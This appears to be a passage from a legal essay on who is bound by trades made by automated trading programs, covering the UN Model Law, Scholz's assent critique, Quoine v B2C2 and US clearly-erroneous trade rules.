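The software company and the exchange are easy to rule out, but the fund and the broker each have a good claim. The guide also mentions the nature of the contract, trade usages and the parties' past practices, which would often point to the broker because brokers routinely send orders under their own codes. The fund could still end up owning the shares, because Article 7 leaves the question of whether the user was acting for somebody else to the ordinary law of agency.

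A firm that trades its own money is bound by its program's trades. The market maker deployed the program, set its quoting rule and earns the spread. It can't disown the sale on the ground that it never saw it, because the guide says that the user need not be aware of the system's individual operations. Under Article 7, an unexpected outcome is also not enough by itself to prevent attribution.

The people who set a program's limits therefore control risk and also help to make the program's orders legally the firm's own. But a firm cannot avoid attribution by setting no limits, because control over the parameters is only one factor. The firm would still have deployed the program and would still take the profits.

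Article 7 attributes an order to a person, but other law determines whether that person is liable or can get out of the contract. The optional Article 8 gives some relief from unexpected actions. The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* shows how courts may apply the older law of mistake to trades between programs.

### Agreement through the exchange's rules

Most trading programs operate on exchanges, where firms accept rules before sending any orders. These rules typically make a member responsible for every order sent under its code and make a match binding on both sides. Someone with authority at the market maker agreed to these rules, perhaps years ago. That person did not know about the 167 shares but could read the rules and decide whether to join.

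Rules can create a contract between people who have never dealt with each other. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), two yacht owners entered a regatta, and each promised the club to obey its rules, which required anyone who broke them to pay for all the damage caused. One yacht sank the other. The House of Lords held that by entering on those terms, the owners had made a contract with each other as well as with the club.

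The Model Law gives priority to this kind of agreement. UNCITRAL's guide says that an agreed procedure for attribution can come from the parties' contract or from platform rules that both have accepted. An exchange rule that attributes every order to the member whose code it carries would decide the contest between the fund and the broker in the broker's favour, at least as far as the market maker is concerned. The fund and the broker would then settle their positions under their own agreement.

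Exchange rules also deal with a problem that did not arise in the car park. The market maker does not know who is buying, and on many exchanges it never finds out. After the match, a clearing house usually buys from the seller and sells to the buyer, so that neither depends on the other to pay. The firms have agreed in advance to deal with whoever the matching computer selects, and then with the clearing house instead.

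For trades on an exchange, the exchange's rules are the most convincing basis for assent, because a person at each firm agreed to them. But the rules bind only those who have accepted them, which normally means members. An investor is bound through an agreement with a broker, and two programs that negotiate directly over the internet may have no common rules at all. In those cases, a court would have to rely on the statutes or infer assent from the decision to put a machine into use.

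### When nobody could have predicted the trade

Scholz thinks these answers too readily treat using a program as agreeing to its contracts. She accepts that courts judge assent by outward conduct, but she argues that the conduct must show an intention to be bound by a contract with particular terms, not just a general wish to make some profitable contract. A firm that launches a black-box program cannot say what contracts the program will make, so in her view the launch is too vague to count as assent to them.

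She compares a black-box program's offer with a similar-looking agreement to buy 1,000 shares at next Friday's market price. In that agreement, the buyer has already decided to buy, and only the price is open. When the program offers $10.02, the price is fixed, but nobody had decided whether to buy until the program acted. She likens the program's offer to an agreement to agree, or to a promise to do something only if it turns out to be worthwhile, which courts do not enforce.

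Scholz distinguishes black-box contracts from standard forms, which bind people who sign them without reading them. She argues that someone who signs a form has chosen not to read words that already exist, but with a black box there is nothing yet for anyone to read. She also doubts whether two programs can strike a bargain as the American doctrine of consideration requires, with each side giving something in exchange for what it gets.

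The point about consideration is the weaker one. In the example, the seller gives 167 shares in return for the buyer's $1,673.34. It is hard to see what human haggling would add, since most people who buy shares or groceries accept the stated price.

The argument about assent is more serious. A fund may be bound by a human trader's purchase that it could not have foreseen, but the trader knew what he was buying. Nobody thinks about each sale the market maker's simple program makes, but somebody could have worked out in advance what the program would do. When a black box trades, nobody foresaw the contract or was aware of it. Scholz's claim is easier to defend if it means that a contract needs either foresight or awareness.

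The usual objective theory of assent requires neither. Under that theory, assent depends on what a reasonable person on the other side would conclude. The market maker's counterparty sees an exact offer of 200 shares at $10.02, on a market where firms send orders because they want to trade. It cannot see whether a person, a simple rule or a black box produced the offer. Scholz herself observes that the other side sees only a price or a rejection. If validity depended on the workings of the seller's program, the buyer could not know whether it owned the shares without inspecting software that the seller keeps secret.

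This reply assumes that the offer counts as the firm's own conduct, which Scholz questions. The Model Law attributes the offer to the program's user, but that does not fully answer her objection. A judge could accept that the offer came from the firm and that the lack of human review is no obstacle, and still hold that the firm had not shown an intention to be bound by these terms. The commission considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was that a system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation could show a person's intentions. The commission left the matter to judges.

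UETA is a harder problem for her argument. She argues that the act was meant to treat electronic and paper contracts equally, and that it would be wrong to enforce a contract simply because it was electronic. That is a fair reading of the act's general purpose. However, section 14 specifically covers contracts whose terms no individual reviewed, and under the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. A court could still say that the drafters had simpler programs in mind.

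The limits on trading programs also answer part of the objection. Scholz accepts that using a program with understandable logic can show that the user intends to be bound, if the program's behaviour is foreseeable and falls within a reasonably firm range of outcomes. Pre-trade controls can create such a range even for a program that nobody understands. Suppose a black box may buy only one company's shares, in orders of up to 100,000, at prices from $49.00 to $51.00. With prices in whole cents, it can choose among 201 prices and 100,000 quantities, or about 20 million orders. Nobody can predict which order it will send, but the full range is easy to describe, and the firm has decided that every order in it is acceptable.

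This argument is weaker if the price limits move with the market, as many do, because the range at three o'clock may include prices that nobody considered at nine. It also shows only that the firm accepted the possible terms, and Scholz would say the firm still left the choice to trade to the program. But a firm that sets hard limits and connects a program to an exchange has done much more than express a wish to make money.

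### Would it help to treat the program as an agent?

To keep these contracts from failing, Scholz proposes that courts treat the program as a "constructive agent" of the firm. The firm would then be bound if it authorised the program's action beforehand or ratified it, meaning that it adopted the action afterwards, for example by accepting its benefits. She expects firms to rely on ratification often, because they cannot specify in advance everything that a black box might do.

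The firm would need some objective evidence that it knew of the program's act and meant to be bound. She suggests three ways to provide it:

- a second program that reports in real time on what the first is doing and why it might be doing it
- insurance against the program's unpredictability
- a "human approval node for each transaction"

A market maker that used the last of these, per-trade approval, would lose most races for its quotes. The reporting program is more realistic. EU and UK firms must already monitor their trading in real time, though the rules do not require them to explain each trade. Insurance is odd evidence of assent. It shows that a firm prepared for losses, but people also insure against events they have not agreed to, such as burglary.

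Ratification would also create a problem of timing. Suppose that a black box buys 100,000 shares at $50, and that by the next morning the price is equally likely to be $51 or $49. If the firm could wait until then to decide whether to adopt the purchase, it would keep a gain of $100,000 and refuse a loss of the same size. On average, it would make

½ × $100,000 + ½ × $0 = $50,000

at the seller's expense. Agency law offers some protection, since the seller can normally withdraw before the buyer ratifies. But then either side could walk away, and the seller would not know whether it still needed to find a buyer. In practice, a firm that received a confirmation and kept the shares would probably ratify the purchase quickly, so the problem would be worst for the trades that firms most wanted to escape.

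Ordinary agency law might bind the firm immediately. A principal is bound by an agent's acts, even those that break private instructions, if the principal's own conduct made the agent appear to have authority for them. A firm that connects a program to an exchange under its own identifying code gives other traders reason to think that it has authorized the program's orders. If courts treated the program as analogous to an agent, they could bind the firm on this basis without evidence that it knew of the trade.

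The analogy has a further weakness, because software cannot hold duties. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience, and if she claims authority she does not have, the other party can usually sue her. A program has no money and cannot be sued, so if its "principal" denied having authorised it, the other party might have nobody to claim from. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that Scholz draws on, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Scholz knows that programs are not persons, so she calls them "constructive" agents, but this qualification leaves out the part of agency law that protects the other party.

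In *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, Cheong and Zou (2025) describe how other scholars disagree over whether the law should treat software as an agent, a tool or a legal person. Paterson and Bant argue that even systems that learn do not make decisions in the way that agency requires, and that calling them agents could help businesses avoid liability for unexpected results. Rizzi and Skead object to treating programs as mere tools, because that ignores how much control people hand over to them. A few writers would give sophisticated software legal personality. A program could then be a party to its own contracts, but sellers would gain little unless somebody also gave it the money to pay.

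The Model Law treats automated systems as tools. UNCITRAL's guide says that they have no independent will or legal personality, and the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest otherwise. "Tool" may be too simple a description of a modern trading program, as Rizzi and Skead say. But treating the program as a tool works better than treating it as an agent when deciding who must pay for 167 shares, because a person or firm is always responsible. The law can hold the user responsible without claiming that the user understood the program.

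Scholz's wider concern is that firms may enforce their programs' profitable contracts while denying that anyone intended the harmful ones. Treating the program as a tool resolves half of this concern, because the firm must accept the bad contracts along with the good. Whether the firm is also responsible for misconduct depends on rules about intent outside contract law.

### Consent to a process, a range or a trade

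Much of this disagreement comes from using one word, consent, for different things. The fund and the market maker could each have agreed to any of the following:

| What a firm consents to | Example | Does a binding trade require it? |
|---|---|---|
| A process | Letting this program make contracts on this exchange | Yes, as judged from the firm's outward conduct |
| A range of terms | Up to 50,000 shares, at no more than $10.50 | Not usually, as far as the other side is concerned |
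| A particular trade | 167 shares at $10.02, at 2:14 p.m. | No, unless the parties or another law require it |

Under UETA and the Model Law, a trade can bind a party even if no person knew about that particular trade. The contract still needs definite terms, but the program can supply them.

A range matters mainly between the people who agreed on it. Suppose a fault makes the broker's program pay $10.60 for the 167 shares, ten cents above the fund's limit. The seller never saw the limit, so it can normally keep the price, and the fund has a complaint against its broker for $16.70. The result could be different if the seller knew that the order was a mistake, but the fund's private limit would not change the contract by itself.

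Contract law therefore requires consent only to the process that produces a trade, and that consent can be minimal. Knight had agreed to the process in the sense that it chose to connect its router to the exchanges. But the orders came from Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using, and if the process means the operation of Power Peg, Knight had withdrawn its consent long before. The traders on the other side could not have known this. They saw orders from a large broker that traded every day, and the law would judge Knight's assent by what they saw.

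## Can a party escape a trade that its program made by mistake?

The firms that traded with Knight could not tell that its orders came from a fault. In other cases, the price alone would show anyone who looked that something had gone wrong. Contract law can release a party whose mistake the other side knew about, but two programs can complete a trade at night, when nobody on either side is there to notice.

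The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding. The fifth, Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have allowed Quoine to undo them.

### How 309 ether sold for 3,092 bitcoin

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers could trade ether (ETH) for bitcoin (BTC). It also made about 98% of the market-making trades there. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's bids and offers.

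B2C2, an English company, made markets on the same exchange with a deterministic program designed almost entirely by Maxime Boonen, one of its directors. The program normally read the 20 best orders on each side of the order book, ignored very small ones, and worked out a starting price, which it then adjusted in several steps. An empty order book would have stopped the program, so Boonen gave it a preset price for each side, which he called a deep price. For sales of ether, he first chose a very high number, then 50 BTC per ETH, and finally 10 BTC. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 BTC.

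On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped posting orders. Nobody at Quoine received an error message, because the setting that triggered those messages was off. Over the next six days, trading used up the remaining orders.

A firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita had borrowed ether from the exchange Quoine. Quoine's computer continually estimated what they would have to pay to buy that ether back at the prices in its order book. If a customer's collateral looked too small, the computer immediately bought the ether with market orders, without contacting the customer.

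A thin order book can make a solvent customer look ruined. Suppose that a customer owes 100 ETH and has 10 BTC as collateral. At 0.04 BTC each, buying back the ether would cost 4 BTC. But if the book contains only 50 ETH at that price and the next offer is at 10 BTC, the estimate becomes

50 × 0.04 + 50 × 10 = 502 BTC

although the price of ether has not changed anywhere else.

Something similar happened on the real exchange late on 19 April. Its forced purchases used up the cheapest offers, then more expensive ones, and finally reached the offers B2C2's program had posted at its preset price. Thirteen trades filled seven of B2C2's orders, at either 9.99999 or 10 BTC per ETH. B2C2 sold about 309 ETH, worth some 12 BTC at the market price, and received about 3,092 BTC. Pulsar had only about 13.5 BTC in its account, but the exchange did not check whether customers could pay and spent about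 3,000 BTC on Pulsar's behalf.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen e-mailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

Either firm could have prevented the trades. Quoine could have tested the Quoter Program after changing the passwords. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so it could have compared its offers with prices elsewhere. Its program limited the size of its sales, but measured them at a notional exchange rate, not at the price B2C2 was asking.

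### What Quoine's own rules allowed

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine argued that it could still cancel the trades because a risk statement on its website reserved a right to cancel any trade at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that this statement was not part of the contract. Quoine had uploaded it in March 2017 without telling users that it changed the terms, and it read like a summary of risks.

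The majority added that the statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered cases in which the exchange's system produced a price the customer had not entered. B2C2's program had submitted the price Boonen had set. The court also refused to imply a general right to reverse abnormal trades, because it would have contradicted the rule that filled orders were irreversible. Quoine therefore needed grounds outside its own rules for arguing that the trades were not binding.

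### When a mistake releases a party

A person usually cannot escape a contract by proving she misunderstood it, because other people have to rely on what she appeared to agree to. Unilateral mistake is an exception that applies when the other party knew about the error. Singapore recognises one version at common law and another in equity, a more flexible body of rules that English judges developed to soften the common law.

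| | Common law | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party must have known | It actually knew of the mistake, or shut its eyes to the obvious | A reasonable person in its position would have known |
| What else it must have done | Nothing | Acted unconscionably, for example by sharp practice |
| Effect | The contract is void, so it never existed | The contract is voidable, so it stands unless a court sets it aside |

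In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore court applied the common-law rule on unilateral mistake. A seller's website had offered laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854, and a group of buyers ordered hundreds. The court found that they had no contract because each of them had known the price was an error.

The difference between void and voidable matters most to people who were not involved in the mistake. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) gives the example of a buyer whose program resells goods before anyone discovers that the first sale was void. Under English law, the buyer never owned the goods, so the later buyers do not own them either, even if they acted honestly. If the first sale is only voidable, a court can protect the later buyers by leaving that sale in place.

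The court treated the trades as contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, so Quoine was not a party to them. The mistake had to be one the customers made. The majority assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on their mistake.

### Why the majority upheld the trades

The majority first asked when the contracts came into existence. Relying on the automatic car park and *Software Solutions Partners*, it held that a contract could form without anyone knowing about it, and that each one formed when one program accepted the other's offer. It looked back to the programming only to establish the relevant knowledge. Clifford Chance misreads the ruling as dating the contracts from the moment people set the programs running, a conclusion it calls "apparently nonsensical". The criticism would be fair if the court had held that.

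Quoine asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trades, and to consider whether they would have agreed to pay 10 BTC for one ether if they had known what was happening. The majority called this exercise wholly artificial. Both sides had chosen a way of trading in which they would not know until afterwards whether they had made a contract or on what terms. They had not bargained for a right to review, confirm or cancel each trade, and the majority refused to give them one after the trading had gone badly.

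The mistake must also concern a term of the contract, not just the circumstances that led a party to agree to it. The court took this rule from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats from a farmer, thinking they were last year's, and received new ones. If the trainer only believed that the oats were old, he had to pay for them, even if the farmer knew what he believed. He could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that he thought it promised old oats.

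The rule can be harsh. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case, a company settled a claim for a ship's delay after getting the date of unloading wrong by 11 days. An employee on the other side noticed the error and kept quiet. The court held that the settlement was binding because the date was not one of its terms.

Pulsar believed that it would never pay a price so far from the market. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, treated this as a mistake about price, which is certainly a term of the contract. The majority disagreed, because the customers' orders were to buy at the best available price and the exchange did so. The customers wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was a mistake about the circumstances rather than a term.

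This reasoning makes it very hard to undo a market order. If a misplaced decimal point had made Pulsar's program offer 4 BTC instead of 0.04 BTC, the program would have made a mistake about a term. But a market order contains no price, so almost any surprise about the price will count as a mistake about the state of the market rather than a term.

### What the programmer knew

The majority could have stopped there, at least on the common-law version, but it went on to assume that the mistake was of the right kind and ask whether B2C2 had known of it.

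Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. If only knowledge at that moment counted, a firm could avoid the doctrine of mistake by trading through a program. The majority therefore looked at the programmer. A deterministic program does what its programmer told it to do, so the programmer's reasons explain the offer. Knowledge counts if the programmer, or the person running the program, has it at any time from the programming until the contract forms. A trader who discovers that a rival's system has broken, and leaves her own program running to profit from it, cannot rely on having known nothing of the fault when she wrote the code.

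The test has two parts:

- Did the programmer know, or should he have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake"?
- Was he acting to take advantage of that mistake?

It is enough for the programmer to have had in mind a type of mistake, such as a mistake about price, even without foreseeing the particular error.

On the facts Thorley found at trial, B2C2 passed the test easily. Boonen knew that the order book might empty and that his program would then offer ether at 10 BTC. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely but possible. He chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He had not thought about customers who traded with borrowed ether, and he did not know that the Quoter Program had failed. He changed his own code on the same day that Quoine changed its passwords, but Thorley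 accepted that this was a coincidence.

Thorley called Boonen's design opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree. The majority said that Boonen could have known of the customers' mistake only if he had foreseen a "perfect storm" that began with the Quoter Program and ended with the trades. His e-mail the next morning did not help Quoine, because it showed only what he knew after the contracts had formed. If anything, his surprise suggested that he had not planned to profit from such a failure. The argument of mistake in equity failed too, because Boonen had neither known of the mistake nor acted unconscionably.

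Quoine's other defences also failed. The two sides had not shared a mistake, because B2C2 had meant to ask for 10 BTC. B2C2 was not unjustly enriched, because it had received the bitcoin under valid contracts.

B2C2 lost one point on appeal. Thorley had found that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, but the Singapore Court of Appeal found no intention to create a trust and left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust at all. B2C2 still had a claim for breach of contract, but Thorley had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself. The price of bitcoin had risen so much by the time of his decision that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The court left the amount of damages for a separate hearing.

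### Lord Mance's dissent

Mance agreed that the contracts had formed, that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel them, and that the customers had made no mistake about a term, so the contracts were not void at common law. But he thought equity could also deal with other fundamental mistakes, and he had no doubt that this was one. Any trader who looked at the trades would have known at once that something had broken.

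He objected most strongly to the majority's focus on the programmer. When two people make a deal, a court asks what each understood in the circumstances of that deal. If a seller who has always quoted prices per piece suddenly quotes the same figure per pound, a buyer who knows the market will realise the seller used the wrong word. Under the majority's test, a court asks what Boonen thought about all possible sales at 10 BTC, months before any of them happened. This leaves out the state of the market on the night of the trades, which is the best evidence of a mistake.

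Mance would instead ask whether a reasonable trader, "given knowledge of the particular circumstances", could have seen the trades as anything other than the result of a major error. Boonen had set his price for events he described as "unfathomable", but no such event occurred. He testified that when he saw the trades he considered an error in Quoine's system or his own, found no obvious one, and then thought something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Mance doubted that this thought could have lasted more than a second, because Boonen's connections to other exchanges would have shown him that nothing of the kind had happened. In his e-mail, Boonen then blamed a breakdown at Quoine. The majority had treated this e-mail as a sign of his innocence, but Mance thought it proved that B2C2 had recognised the mistake as soon as anyone there saw it.

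Mance also had to explain what B2C2 had done wrong, since it had not caused the error or known about it in time. He said its unconscionable conduct was keeping the money. He compared the case with *McDonald v Coys of Kensington* (2004), an English case in which he had given the main judgment. A man bought a vintage car and, through the seller's mistake, also received a valuable personalised number plate that he had not paid for. The buyer had not caused the mistake, but he had to pay for the plate if he chose to keep it.

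Under Mance's approach, the contracts would be voidable, not void, so a court could protect anyone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. He also denied that using a program means accepting whatever it does.

A few changes to the facts show where the two approaches differ:

| Change to the facts | Majority | Mance |
|---|---|---|
| None | The trades stand | Quoine can undo them |
| Boonen hears on 15 April that the Quoter Program has failed, and leaves his own program running to profit from it | B2C2 has the necessary knowledge, but Quoine must still prove the right kind of mistake | Quoine can undo them |
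| Ether really does rise to 10 BTC on every exchange that night | The trades stand | The trades stand |
| B2C2's program sells all the bitcoin to innocent buyers before morning | The trades stand | A court could refuse to undo them |

### Certainty or correction?

Firms often act on a trade within seconds. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold about 1,000 BTC, slightly less than a third of the bitcoin, on nine other exchanges. If Quoine takes back the original bitcoin, B2C2 has to replace the 1,000 BTC it sold, and if the price has risen by 5% in the meantime, that costs it the equivalent of an extra 50 BTC. Mance noted these sales but gave them little weight because nobody had argued that they prevented a reversal. In a faster or larger market, such sales could matter a great deal, and the firm that had acted on the trade would have good reason to complain about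 a reversal.

Enforcing the trades also puts the loss on the side that could most easily have prevented it. Quoine forgot the update, had its warnings switched off and did not check whether its customers could pay. An exchange that loses a case like this has a strong reason to test its systems.

Mance replied that people who make mistakes are usually at fault in some way, and the law helps them anyway. The same failure could happen without carelessness, for example if a mouse ate through the cable to the Quoter Program. He did not think the parties had accepted the risk just because their contracts had no rule for such cases. He accepted that they could have included one, but the same is true in most situations where courts have developed the law of mistake.

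The majority's rule also gives traders an incentive that the judgment does not address. Suppose that a market maker posts offers at 250 times the market price, and that in any year there is a one in 500 chance that a broken system will accept them and hand over 3,080 BTC more than the ether is worth. On average, the offers earn

3,080 ÷ 500 ≈ 6 BTC a year

at almost no risk. If courts let market makers keep such gains, all of them should post these offers. If courts reverse the trades, the offers earn nothing, but a preset price can still keep a program running when the order book is empty.

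A programmer is also safer if he gives little thought to who might accept his price. Boonen won partly because he had not considered in detail how a sale at 10 BTC might come about. A more careful programmer might have concluded that only a broken system would pay that much, and could then have lost the case. The majority's reference to what a programmer should have known only reduces this problem, because relief in equity also requires that the programmer acted unconscionably.

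Mance's test is harder to apply to less extreme prices. During the flash crash of 2010, thousands of trades took place at least 60% away from earlier prices. A reasonable trader might have blamed a broken computer, panic, or a very large intentional sale. Under Mance's test, a party could escape a trade only if error was the sole plausible explanation, so many of those trades would probably have stood, though firms would have had to wait for a court to decide which ones.

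For the trades in *Quoine*, Mance has the better argument. The price was absurd, B2C2 saw this within hours, and no buyer of the resold bitcoin stood to lose it. His approach would be much less attractive if courts used it to check whether prices were fair in general, because firms could not then safely act on any unusual trade. Clifford Chance also sides with him, and would let courts develop a remedy for trades so plainly wrong that a person would recognise the error immediately.

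### Criticism of the programmer test

Before the appeal was decided, Kelvin Low and Mik (2019) criticised the focus on the programmer in Thorley's trial ruling in *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*. They made two main objections. First, Thorley had asked whether Boonen meant to exploit other people's errors, but the law of mistake is supposed to depend on what a party knew, not on its motives. They argued that requiring a bad motive turns the doctrine into a weak form of deceit. Second, a programmer cannot know about a mistake that nobody has made yet.

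The majority answered them by name, saying that programmers do not have to be prophets because the test is only whether they had a type of mistake in mind. This answers the objection about prophecy but not the one about motive, since the majority's own test includes whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of the mistake. A firm that trades through a program is therefore better protected than a person who trades by hand, because at common law a buyer who knows that a price is wrong cannot enforce the contract, whether or not he set out to exploit the error.

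Low and Mik illustrate the unfairness by reversing the roles in the printer case. When the seller's website made the mistake, the court could examine what the human buyers knew. Suppose a shopper means to offer S$3,854 for a printer but types S$38,540, and the seller's program accepts any offer above the list price. A shop assistant would have noticed the mistake. The programmer was thinking of ordinary customers when he wrote the rule, so the seller would probably keep the money. Low and Mik would use the imaginary meeting that both Thorley and the majority rejected. In their view, a firm can give up its right to know about each contract, but doing so should not make it immune from the law of mistake.

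The majority also worded its test in two ways that can lead to different results. In the main version, the programmer must know that *only* a mistaken party would accept. Elsewhere, it is enough that he foresaw, or should have foreseen, that a mistake *might* arise and designed the program to exploit it. Suppose a program searches for offers that appear to have a misplaced decimal point. A few of those offers will be genuine, perhaps from somebody who desperately needs cash, so a trade made by mistake could stand under the main version. The looser version would let the mistaken party escape the trade. It is the better version because the programmer built the program to profit from errors.

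It is also unclear who counts as the programmer. Boonen designed the program and was also a director of B2C2, so the court did not have to choose between the two roles. Many firms buy their programs from people who know nothing about the exchange where the programs will run. Cheong and Zou report Dhanoa's argument, in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, that a contracting party's relationship with its programmer resembles a client's relationship with a lawyer. On this view, a court should focus on what the contracting party knew, including when it chose the program and decided to use it. This would work better for bought software, where the buyer usually sets the prices and limits.

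Other scholars are closer to the majority's view. Loke, whom Cheong and Zou also discuss, thinks the majority was right to consider only mistakes about terms, because contract law concerns what people appear to have agreed. Ooi (2018), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, would hold people to what their software communicates unless the other party knows of the mistake. Ooi (2019) widens the exception to cases where the other party objectively has reason to believe a material error has occurred. The wider exception would again depend on timing in the B2C2 case, because the company had no such reason until the morning.

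Cheong and Zou would rely less on mistake and more on unconscionability, which concerns unfair advantage. The traditional version would not have helped Quoine much, because in Singapore the victim must have a serious infirmity that the other party exploits, and nobody suggested that Pulsar had one. They see more promise in two statutory versions. Australian consumer law allows a court to examine a "system of conduct", which might include a practice of posting absurd prices and waiting for someone's computer to fail. The High Court of Australia had already applied that provision in *Productivity Partners*, and their proposal builds on the decision. The other version is a "sliding scale" inspired by the US Uniform Commercial Code, on which very unfair terms can make up for weaker evidence of an unfair process. A price 250 times too high would count heavily on such a scale, though a court might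 hesitate to use the scale to protect professional traders.

As far as the court knew, *Quoine* was the first case in which anyone had argued unilateral mistake about an algorithmic trade. Cheong and Zou still used it as their central example five years later. The test in *Quoine* assumes a deterministic program, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose knowledge should count when the program is not deterministic.

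### The same trades under the UN Model Law

Article 8 of the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with unexpected actions by automated systems. In its guide, UNCITRAL (2025) starts from the principle that a party who uses such a system bears the risk of what it does. Article 8 makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
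- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

In *Quoine*, the unexpected actions were the forced purchases at about 10 BTC. If the law attributes them to Pulsar and Tomita, they probably meet the first condition. That condition is meant to cover outcomes that a party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, if it had known about them from the outset, and no customer would knowingly have paid 250 times the market price. UNCITRAL explains that an action can be unexpected even if the system worked as designed, so it would not matter that the exchange correctly bought at the best available price.

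B2C2 could reply that anyone who lets an exchange buy at any available price should expect bad prices when the order book is thin. That argument is fair for a price 20% too high but much less convincing for this one. It would be stronger against Quoine than against its customers, because Quoine had designed the system and could have seen that its own orders were missing.

The second condition is harder to apply. Nobody at B2C2 knew anything was wrong when the trades happened, but by 6:15 the next morning Boonen knew that something had gone badly wrong. According to the guide, the first condition applies at the time of the action, but neither the guide nor Article 8 specifies a time for the second. The article prevents a party from *relying* on an action, so a court could reasonably ask what B2C2 knew when it first tried to hold Quoine to the trades, and Quoine would then win. A court that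 asked what B2C2 knew at the moment of the trades would have to decide whether "could reasonably be expected to have known" refers to somebody watching the screen or somebody asleep, which is much the same question that divided the judges in Singapore.

Article 8 would still remove two of Quoine's difficulties, because it does not require a mistake about a term and B2C2's motives would be irrelevant. But it applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", and B2C2 would point out that every user had accepted Quoine's rule that filled orders were irreversible. A court might decide that this rule settled who bore the risk. Article 8 also leaves in place any exchange rules for reversing erroneous trades, and it does not protect people who have since bought the bitcoin.

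The drafters made Article 8 optional because they disagreed about whether it was needed. Some thought existing law could deal with unexpected actions, and that a new rule might interfere with national contract law and established trade practice. The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same law to a contract regardless of how the parties make it, because a trader who made the same error by telephone could not use it.

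The drafters left out a general rule on state of mind because it matters in law for so many different purposes. A court may need to find an intention to make an offer, knowledge of somebody else's mistake, or good faith, and the relevant evidence may differ each time. A single rule that always looked to the system's design, for example, would have favoured the majority's approach in *Quoine* even where what happened the next morning was better evidence. Judges in a country that adopts the Model Law will therefore still have to decide whether to ask what the programmer had in mind or what a trader would have seen.

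## When can an exchange cancel a trade after it is made?

Quoine lost partly because its users had never agreed to a rule that let it cancel trades at absurd prices. Stock and futures exchanges usually have such a rule. It lets an exchange official void a trade if the price was far enough from the market price, without finding out what either trader's programmer knew.

These rules partly make up for the lack of a check by a person before each trade, but a person examines a trade afterward only if one of the firms complains in time or the exchange's staff notice it.

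### The US thresholds

US exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous". The rule text filed by Nasdaq (2022), one of the two largest US stock exchanges, defines this as an obvious error in any term, including the price or the number of shares. But in practice, the thresholds for stock trades depend only on price, so a mistake about quantity, like Citigroup's in 2022, gives no right to cancel if the price was close to the market price.

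The official normally compares the price with the last trade in the same share on any US market. Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing*, its guide for firms that want to complain, gives these thresholds:

| Last price, or type of event | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., shares without price bands | Before 9:30 a.m. or after 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
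| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The middle column rarely applies, because most shares have price bands during the day. The bands are a range around the average price of the previous five minutes, and exchanges are not allowed to match orders outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the range, trading pauses for five minutes.

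Until 2022, an exchange could allow a trade because its price was inside the bands and then cancel it as clearly erroneous. In a notice in the Federal Register (2022), the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) proposed ending most daytime reviews, arguing that preventing a bad trade was better than canceling it and that firms needed to know which trades would stand. The other US exchanges made the same change. TXSE's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice from the new Texas Stock Exchange, confirms that US stock exchanges still share the same rule.

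Exchanges can still review daytime trades if the price bands were missing, if an exchange's own fault let a trade through outside them, or if the trade took place during an official halt. In a few cases, they can also review trades made when the bands were set at the wrong prices. In one of NYSE's examples, a company replaces every ten of its $5 shares with one new share, which should be worth $50. Trading opens at $5 by mistake, and the computer sets bands from $4.50 to $5.50, so every trade inside them is priced about 90% too low.

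### One purchase at three times of day

Suppose a share last traded at $10.00, and a fault makes a firm's program buy 1,000 shares at $12.40. The firm has overpaid by $2,400.

The purchase could not happen at 2:14 p.m. If the share's bands are 10% wide, the exchange will not match orders above $11.00. The program could still buy at $10.90, and the firm would have to accept that trade.

At 5:10 p.m., there are no bands. The threshold is 20%, so a purchase is clearly erroneous from

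$10.00 × 1.20 = $12.00

The firm has until 5:40 p.m. to complain, and if it does, Nasdaq would probably void the purchase. But the official may consider other factors, such as news, so the trade might stand if the company had announced a takeover at 5:05. If the program had paid $11.99, the firm would have overpaid by $1,990 and could recover nothing.

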